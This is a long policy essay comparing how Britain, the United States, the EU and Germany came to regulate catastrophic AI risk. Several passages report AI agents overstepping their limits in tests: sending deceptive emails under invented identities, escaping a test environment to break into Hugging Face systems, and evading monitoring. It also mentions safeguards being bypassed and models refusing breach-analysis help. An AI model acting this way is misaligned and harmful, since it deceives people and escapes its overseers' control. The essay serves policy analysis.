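The people most worried about AI catastrophe already worked in Britain and the United States. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, set out to build general machine intelligence, and its founders talked about the dangers from early on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was at Oxford when he wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on losing control of AI. In California, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave the risks of advanced AI as a reason for starting their companies. Germany and Japan had strong AI researchers, but no leading laboratory whose chief executive warned ministers that his own product might end in disaster.

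Rich donors paid for much of the policy work. The largest was Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023 Politico reported that a group it supported was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Two months later Politico reported that the research organization RAND, another recipient, had helped to draft parts of President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Critics thought the money drew attention away from present dangers and toward remote ones. The funding did give its recipients access to government, but it is harder to tell whether it changed anyone's mind, because offices that accept such a fellow are probably already interested.

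Prominent scientists then made the warning respectable. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. On 30 May he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too.

German opponents of nuclear power had to build their own institute to find experts who would contradict the industry, but in AI the industry's own leaders gave the warning, and politicians already wanted to meet them. Sunak received the same three executives at Downing Street on 24 May, and in June he announced that their companies would give Britain early access to their models for safety research. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told a US Senate hearing on 16 May that the government should license the most powerful models. Skeptics suspected self-interest,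 since the warnings made the companies' products seem impressive and small rivals would struggle to get a license.

### Britain's institute without a statute

Sunak put Ian Hogarth, an investor, in charge of a task force with £100 million. Hogarth had argued in the *Financial Times* that April for slowing the race to "God-like AI". In a speech on 26 October, Sunak warned that in extreme cases humanity might lose control of AI completely, but said that Britain would not rush to regulate it. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.

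The summit took place at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking center, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments also commissioned a scientific report under the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, and several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. The task force became the AI Safety Institute.

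Some people defended the focus on present harms that week. More than a hundred trade unions, campaigners and academics complained in an open letter that the summit had shut out the people AI was already affecting. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, said in London that losing health coverage because of a faulty algorithm is also existential for the person who loses it.

In February 2025 Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said that it would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. Many people took this as a retreat from the catastrophic framing, though the institute dropped some present harms and kept most of the catastrophic ones, and its research on loss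 of control continued.

The institute now produces some of the best evidence on the subject. In July 2026 it reported the unauthorized actions by AI agents mentioned earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models invented GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails to real software maintainers. The institute had given them internet access and deliberately switched off some safeguards, so the tests do not show how often customers would see such behavior. The institute responded by tightening its own network.

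Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that make the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the promise more vaguely. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the planned bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. Schwab and colleagues still found no binding duties on model developers at the end of July 2026.

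Institutional explanations predicted this for Britain, where officials prefer to settle matters privately with companies. The record fits Jasanoff's account less well. She describes a public that trusts experienced people and plain demonstrations. Sunak did rely on experienced people, but in 2023 nobody could show him a model able to cause a catastrophe, and Britain acted largely on forecasts. The best defense of her account is that Britain then paid for an institute whose job is to produce demonstrations.

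### A federal order and three state laws

Biden signed his executive order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies, on 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley. It used a Korean War-era law to make developers report any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, along with the results of their safety tests. It also told agencies to deal with discrimination, privacy and the surveillance of workers, so it covered both framings. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That June his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

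By then the argument had moved to the states. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Newsom objected that it regulated models by size, regardless of how people used them. He asked a group of experts for advice, which became the report by Bommasani and colleagues. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a much milder bill.

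SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law does not ensure that the framework is good. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, often warns about extinction but whose framework covers the required headings superficially.

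New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating it down to roughly match the Californian law. The top fine fell from $30 million to $3 million. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which adds audits by outside firms. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

Republican leaders in Congress, meanwhile, had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to sue states with "onerous" AI laws and to limit some of their federal funding, including broadband funds (Roll Call, *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*, 2026). The Justice Department later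 joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. So the administration's early legal action targeted a law on present harm, while the state laws on catastrophic risk stayed in force.

### Mythos, April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, and shared it with selected partners for defensive work. Bullock writes that until then the White House had mostly dismissed warnings about AI and national security and had tried to override state safety laws. Within weeks, senior officials were publicly discussing a licensing system for frontier models, like the one for new medicines.

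Reactions inside the administration were divided. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and technology executives had telephoned him first. The narrower order he signed on 2 June gave officials 60 days to devise a secret test of models' hacking abilities and a scheme under which developers may show the government a qualifying model up to 30 days before release. Developers do not have to take part, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains.

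Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department took the much harsher step of putting export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, a newly released public version with extra safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic could comply only by switching both off for every customer in the world. According to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, Amazon had reportedly told officials how a user could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic agreed to strengthen its filters, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back for a limited set of American organizations. At the government's request, OpenAI showed its GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners before releasing them publicly on 9 July.

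On 4 August, officials presented the voluntary scheme to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others at the White House. The public has not seen it. Attendees could not photograph the document, so companies are partly relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the final version had no procedure for reporting incidents publicly. Nolan's sources say it leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would exempt the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The developer's own staff reportedly have limited access to a model while officials examine it, which matters because a company can do damage with a model it has never released.

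The arrangement drew criticism from several sides. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime", while Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that rules only the companies have read protect nobody. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed in September that the White House had still not published the framework. Britain's arrangement is also voluntary, but the institute there publishes many of its findings.

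### Hugging Face, July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. It did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said the agent was its own. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, models undergoing a security evaluation had escaped their test environment, and one of them was unreleased and running without the usual safety filters.

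The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read some internal data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts. Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks that their models had also broken into outside systems during testing. EU officials asked for information about both Mythos and the intrusion.

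Within two days of OpenAI's admission, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Their co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited the escape in the announcement from Trahan's office, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which lists the intrusion as an example of the danger.

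Both bills were largely ready before Hugging Face disclosed the incident. Obernolte and Trahan had published a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June, and Trahan said she backed it because of Mythos. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the text of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before the disclosure. That bill requires developers to report an incident only if it happens outside structured testing and meets conditions such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage. OpenAI's models were in a test when they escaped, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report the incident its sponsors cite.

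### What the laws and bills require

| Measure | Duties of developers | Powers of government | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Fines up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Much the same, but report within 72 hours | Fines up to $3 million for repeat violations | Enacted |
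| **Illinois, SB 315** | As in New York, plus independent audits | Fines up to $3 million for repeat violations | Enacted |
| **Great American AI Act** (Obernolte–Trahan draft) | Much as in California, plus an audit every six months | Licensing of auditors; fines up to $1 million a day; three-year bar on state laws about AI development | Draft only |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Frameworks, audits and incident reports, scaled to the developer's size | Commerce Department oversight; a national standard in place of state rules | Introduced |
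| **Senate draft** (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Design models with the aim of preventing catastrophe | Block the release of unsafe models, subject to appeal in court; override state laws | Under negotiation when last reported |
| **Hawley–Blumenthal bill** | Take part in federal testing | Energy Department tests for dangers including loss of control | Introduced |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Be able to slow, suspend or shut down the most powerful models | Homeland Security can order a shutdown | Introduced |

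The Senate draft would go furthest. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the draft's terms, based on aides and a lobbyist. Nobody had published the text by mid-September, and the senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

Preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law, divides people who otherwise agree about the danger. Bullock considers the Great American AI Act the best federal proposal on frontier AI so far but thinks Congress should reject it as written. The draft would bar states from "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No earlier preemption statute uses that phrase, so nobody can predict which laws would survive in court. Trahan's office says in a briefing paper that the bill would displace a Californian law requiring summaries of training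 data (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), as well as the three frontier laws.

Bullock's main argument for a federal law is that the Commerce Department has decades of experience writing detailed rules and, under the draft, could set minimum standards for frameworks like xAI's and revoke the licenses of lax auditors. But the Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident left out models that deceive their developers to avoid monitoring, which the state laws include. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the FRONTIER Act for giving employees no channel for reporting violations.

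None of the federal bills had become law when voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. AI was rarely the main campaign issue, as Smith (2026) points out in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill the old one has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors may find it easier to pass a new bill than to get it signed. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects Trump to veto anything heavy-handed, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is weak.

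### Is the American pattern adversarial and event-driven?

Robert Kagan describes American regulation as a system in which rivals fight over detailed rules in court, and his account fits the struggle between Washington and the states quite well. The president ordered lawsuits against state laws, and when a company sued Colorado, the Justice Department joined the suit. Even the Senate draft includes a right to challenge the government in federal court.

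The White House's dealings with the AI laboratories resemble the private bargaining that scholars usually find in Britain, but with less disclosure. The suspension of Fable 5, the most drastic American action on frontier AI so far, involved no hearing and no published evidence, and Anthropic resolved it by negotiation. The review scheme rests on classified tests and a document that companies may not copy. Claims of national security probably explain this secrecy. Complaints about it fit Jasanoff's picture of Americans, who expect to see evidence tested in the open. Trahan, for example, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

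Jasanoff's account also predicted that Americans would keep disputing the danger, and they do. In September 2026, as industry leaders issued new warnings, Trump called the issue a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes a rally that brought together Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders in Washington the same week. The dispute divides both parties, unlike the environmental politics Vogel described.

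Events explain the timing of federal action fairly well. The administration changed its approach within two months of Mythos, and bills appeared within days of the Hugging Face admission. But Mythos harmed no one when it was announced. It demonstrated a dangerous ability, which is the kind of evidence Jasanoff thought would move the British. Events explain the state laws less well, because California and New York acted in 2025 without any AI disaster, in response to forecasts, expert advice and several years of lobbying.

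The Hugging Face bills also resemble Germany's response to Fukushima, when politicians restored a nuclear exit law they had written years before. So far the American accident has produced less. By early December, more than four months after the intrusion, Congress had passed nothing in response. Rules could still tighten by mid-2028, which would fit the prediction that they do so within about two years of visible harm.

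### The case for industrial rivalry

Rivalry with China may explain why federal rules have stayed voluntary despite the alarm. Trump withdrew the first version of his June order over fears for American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The version he signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Johnson objected to a moratorium because the country would "lose our edge to China". Democrats also use this argument. In August, senators complained in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension of Fable 5. They added that American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyze the break-in,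 so the company had used a Chinese model.

Rivalry among American companies also matters. The firms that helped to shape the review scheme already lead the market, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favors them over smaller developers, who cannot prepare for rules they have not read. Preemption would spare the leading firms from following many different state laws. This fits Yandle's account of "Baptists and bootleggers", in which some people support a regulation on moral grounds and others because they profit from it, although here some of those who stand to profit also signed the statement about extinction.

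The suspension of Fable 5 is the strongest evidence against this view. A government concerned above all with beating China would be unlikely to shut down one of its country's best AI products worldwide for nearly three weeks. Defenders can reply that export controls are also part of the rivalry, since they are meant to keep dangerous abilities from foreign enemies. Officials may well have seen it that way, but if rivalry can explain both leniency and severity, it can't predict which to expect. The evidence better supports a more modest view, that Washington is lenient until officials think a model threatens national security, and then acts quickly with whatever powers it has.

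Rivalry does not explain the states' behavior well. California is home to most of the leading American laboratories and has more to lose from driving them away than any other state, yet it passed the first frontier AI law. The law was mild enough for Anthropic to endorse, and it required little new work from the big developers, who were already publishing much of what it requires. The governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have demanded more of them, after OpenAI and other companies opposed it. This suggests that American legislators can act on catastrophic warnings without an accident, so long as the leading companies find the result acceptable. A federal law allowing officials to block a release over the developers' objections would be good evidence against that interpretation.

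## How did the EU come to regulate catastrophic AI risk?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to take a frontier model off the market over its developer's objections. But the Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for frontier models and dealt mostly with harms that AI was already causing.

### A law about uses

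The proposal followed the design of EU laws on products such as toys and lifts, under which a maker states what the product is for and checks that it meets the legal requirements for that purpose before selling it. For AI, the requirements depended on how dangerous the use was. The proposal banned a few uses, including social scoring by public authorities, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or helping decide who gets a loan. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to count as high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024).

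General-purpose models don't fit this design because they have no single purpose to check. *A law for foundation models*, as they were then usually called, compares them to "digital plasticine". Under the proposal, a company that supplied a model for someone else's product only had to cooperate with the product's maker.

National governments, which share lawmaking with the European Parliament, were slow to fill the gap. A draft from November 2021, when Slovenia chaired their talks, excluded general-purpose AI. France's draft the next year added some duties for it, but only where customers might use it for high-risk purposes. The governments agreed on a version of the French approach on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They left the details for later, and Kutterer points out that a developer could avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

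### ChatGPT and the European Parliament

ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by January 2023. Its release surprised European policymakers, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), and led them to change the AI Act significantly. Parliament had been slower than the governments to agree its position, so it still had time to respond.

Outside experts with very different worries pressed for the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which focuses mainly on present harms, published a statement by more than 50 experts and organizations against exempting these models. The signatories included Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR and a prominent critic of talk about extinction. The Future of Life Institute, which had just published an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, had been lobbying for the Act to cover general-purpose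 AI since before ChatGPT's release. Both institutes wanted duties for model developers, AI Now because flaws such as bias spread into every product built on a model, and the Future of Life Institute because the model itself might become dangerous.

Parliament voted on 14 June 2023 to make developers test their foundation models and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. These duties applied to every foundation model, and the list of risks did not include loss of control.

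Negotiators from Parliament, the governments and the Commission reached a deal on 8 December, although Germany, France and Italy had resisted binding rules for foundation models only weeks before. The deal placed light duties on every general-purpose model and heavier ones on a few very capable models, which the negotiators said posed "systemic risk". The term also appears in the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, where it covers problems such as disinformation on services with tens of millions of users.

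According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), systemic risk in the AI Act covers serious harm to health, safety, basic rights, security or society in general. One of the Act's introductory paragraphs mentions both models that copy themselves and harmful discrimination. A legislator worried about bioweapons and one worried about racial bias could therefore vote for the same category, which may have made agreement easier.

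### Von der Leyen and the extinction warning

Between Parliament's vote and the final deal, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), took up the catastrophic framing. In *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, delivered on 13 September, she read out the statement on the risk of extinction from AI that Hinton and the heads of the leading laboratories had signed that May, and called for a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, like the one that advises governments on climate change.

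The speech shows that the warning was well received in Brussels, but it is weak evidence that the warning changed the law. Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models three months before the speech, and von der Leyen asked legislators to adopt the Act quickly without proposing changes.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions, thinks the framing mainly helped the industry. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead drew attention to imagined future dangers, which made documented problems such as discrimination look small and made the companies seem the only people able to control their creations. He notes that the Commission's documents from 2021 never mentioned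 the collapse of society, and that von der Leyen praised voluntary rules accepted by American companies seconds after quoting the warning. He writes that she pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months later.

The last point is wrong about the timing, because the Commission proposed its main changes to the Act in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. Kayser-Bril also offers no evidence that the companies planned the strategy, and he suggests that they probably just saw that the story worked and kept telling it. His suspicion fits a June 2023 report in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to keep its general-purpose models out of the high-risk category while its chief executive was calling for regulation elsewhere. But if companies hoped that talk of catastrophe would spare them regulation, it failed in Europe, where the law gave them extra duties for their largest models.

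People who take the warning seriously have given a partial reply. In November 2026 three policy groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) and researchers including Stuart Russell sent an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk (2026) summarizes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They did not mention AlgorithmWatch, but they cited dangerous hacking abilities in the latest models and cases that year in which AI systems had attacked European computers. Kayser-Bril wrote in April, before most of these events, that the executives relied more on science-fiction films than on facts. That described 2023 better than it describes the present. His other claim, that companies gain when politicians attend to future dangers, could be true even if the dangers are real.

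### How the rules work

A model falls into the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Few models besides GPT-4 were above that threshold when negotiators chose it. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model is an exception. As under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, the company has to produce the evidence. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the category on its own initiative, and it can change the threshold without new legislation.

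The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and hacking. These duties add to those for every general-purpose model, which mostly concern documentation. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) found that most of the requirements were disclosures to authorities or to companies building on the model. Only one, a summary of the training data, had to be public. California relies much more on publication, so outsiders can at least see how a company describes its precautions.

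Some dangerous models may fall outside the category of general-purpose AI with systemic risk. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission's guidelines also treat the ability to generate language, or images and video from text, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could classify ESM3 by reading "generality" more broadly, or could rewrite the guidelines to cover models that do many different tasks within biology. Without such a change, a chatbot with some knowledge of biology faces stricter rules than a specialized tool that biologists might find more useful.

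### The Code of Practice

The Act does not explain how to assess the risk of something that has never happened. The Commission left that to a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, which independent experts wrote with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause human extinction, chaired one of the drafting groups.

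The Code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior

Early drafts also listed large-scale discrimination, but the drafters later moved it to a second group of risks that companies only have to consider. At this stage the focus on catastrophic risk displaced a present harm, even though the category was broad enough to include both.

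For each risk, a signatory decides in advance what level would be unacceptable, tests the model, adds safeguards and sends the Commission a report before release. It must report the most serious incidents within days, such as two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

One explanation described earlier predicted that the EU would treat warnings of catastrophe as a product safety issue, with detailed checks before sale. The Code does tie the danger to a product and its release, but it does not require anyone to approve the model first. The November open letter objected that the most demanding duties rely on companies' self-reporting, and asked the EU to develop the means to verify it.

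Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed the Code. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The Act still applies to Meta and the Chinese companies if they offer general-purpose models in the EU, but they have to show in some other way that they comply.

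### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order changes, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The rules apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and refusing to answer a request is an offence, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

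Few people are available to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit of the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, had 36 staff in late July. A Commission official told Soares that the whole office had 145. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Britain's institute already had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

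The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked how much access outside evaluators get. At the same time, the office questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, so the first round of enforcement was not mainly about catastrophic risk.

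The office then faced a harder case in the summer's break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. By 9 October the Commission had formally demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

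The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the arguments from Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, said that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests. A Commission official replied that the AI Office will not police testing, but that the Act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The American Kill Switch Act has a similar gap for incidents during tests. EU and American legislators seem to have assumed that the danger begins when a company releases a model.

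In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

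### Present harms wait until 2027

The rules on systemic risk took effect on schedule, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that legislators agreed on in 2026, postponed the part of the Act that had been its core in 2021.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
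| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and exams | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |

The EU has therefore not stopped regulating present harms. Its bans took effect first, and the Omnibus added another. But the Act's main protections for people unfairly rejected by hiring software do not apply until December 2027. These include the duty of some organizations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. National governments, which must enforce most of these rules, are also behind schedule. Gao cites a European Parliament briefing that found only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission their contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

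The delay fits Kayser-Bril's argument better than the speech did, though there is a more mundane explanation. The Commission said that the technical standards that companies needed for high-risk systems were not ready. A code for about a dozen developers is also much quicker to write than standards for thousands of employers, banks and machine makers.

### Precaution or foreign products?

The dates support the view that the EU acted from precaution. It had binding duties to assess systemic risk, and a code naming loss of control, about a year before the Hugging Face intrusion. The Act was changed in response to ChatGPT, a popular product that had done little visible harm. By the measure of relative precaution used in the study of 100 risks, the EU is ahead of the United States on frontier AI, but California's law took effect in January 2026, only five months after the EU's duties began.

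The economic-interest explanation also predicted that the EU would regulate strictly, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. The Omnibus further supports this explanation. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. The EU postponed only the high-risk rules, which affect many European firms. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and their heaviest duties fall on a small group of mostly foreign firms.

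An importer also has few ways to influence a technology other than regulating it. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* predicted that the EU would be a major user of generative AI and expressed hope that its market power would steer the technology toward European values. Ebers (2024) argues that the Act neither will nor should have a "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules through global firms that Vogel described for chemicals. The Act may or may not have this effect on frontier models. A developer trains one model for the whole world, so tests done to meet EU rules also benefit users elsewhere, but it can release the model in Europe months later or not at all.

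Economic interests could explain why the rules impose strict duties on foreign companies, but not why those duties extend beyond copyright and privacy to loss of control. The Code covers loss of control because people who feared it helped to write it. Enforcement may now also harm the EU. When the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe retaliation. By early December the Commission was nevertheless preparing its first cases under the systemic-risk rules, against two American companies whose models many European firms use. If the EU cared only about trade, it would probably have dropped the matter.

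## Is Germany more receptive to warnings of present harm than of catastrophe?

In November 2023, weeks before the EU agreed on its AI Act, the German government tried to keep binding rules for foundation models out of the law. In a joint paper obtained by Reuters, Germany, France and Italy argued that the danger lies in how people use AI, not in the technology itself. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing what each model can do and where it fails. There would be no penalties for violations at first, but they could be added later.

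Until 2025, it was mostly true that German officials worried about privacy and discrimination but were unconcerned by talk of catastrophe. The paper seems to confirm this common view, but the view fits 2026 much less well.

### Expert bodies that studied AI in use

In 2018 the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, set up an inquiry commission on AI with 19 legislators and 19 outside experts. Its six working groups studied the economy, the state, health, work and education, transport, and the media. The final report, published in autumn 2020, ran to about 800 pages and called for "human-centred" AI. No group was devoted to loss of control or mass-casualty misuse. But this is weak evidence that Germany was unusual, because hardly any parliament was discussing such dangers then. A British House of Lords committee that reported in 2018 also dealt mainly with data, jobs and accountability.

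The German Ethics Council, an advisory body whose members include lawyers, theologians, doctors and philosophers, published *Mensch und Maschine* (human and machine) on 20 March 2023, two days before the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. The opinion covers medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. Its main test is whether an AI system increases or reduces people's ability to make their own responsible decisions. The Bundestag's president requested the opinion in 2020, so its scope was set before ChatGPT existed.

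The council also argued that software has no reason or intentions, and so cannot act or bear responsibility. Anyone who accepts this will be more inclined to ask who is using a system and what for than what the system might do by itself. But this doesn't settle how dangerous a system is. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did the same damage whether or not they had intentions in the council's sense.

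### Privacy and the workplace

Powerful institutions in Germany have long backed warnings about present harm. A German state passed the world's first data protection law in 1970. In 1983 the Constitutional Court, ruling on a census, recognized people's right to decide how others use their personal data. In February 2023 the same court struck down rules that let police in two states run automated analyses of large databases. In 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent users' data to China.

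Employees can raise concerns through works councils, which they elect to represent them inside a company. The councils have a say before the employer introduces technology that can monitor people. Since 2021 they have also been able to bring in an outside expert, at the employer's expense, when they have to assess AI. These rights have limits. In January 2024 a Hamburg labor court let a company allow its staff to use ChatGPT through private accounts, over the works council's objection. It reasoned that the employer could not see what staff did in those accounts.

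Until 2026, Germans who feared surveillance could go to a court, a regulator or an elected colleague, but those who feared an AI-designed virus had no office to contact. That difference alone could lead Germans to talk mostly about present harm, even if they feared catastrophe just as much.

### The industrial motive in 2023

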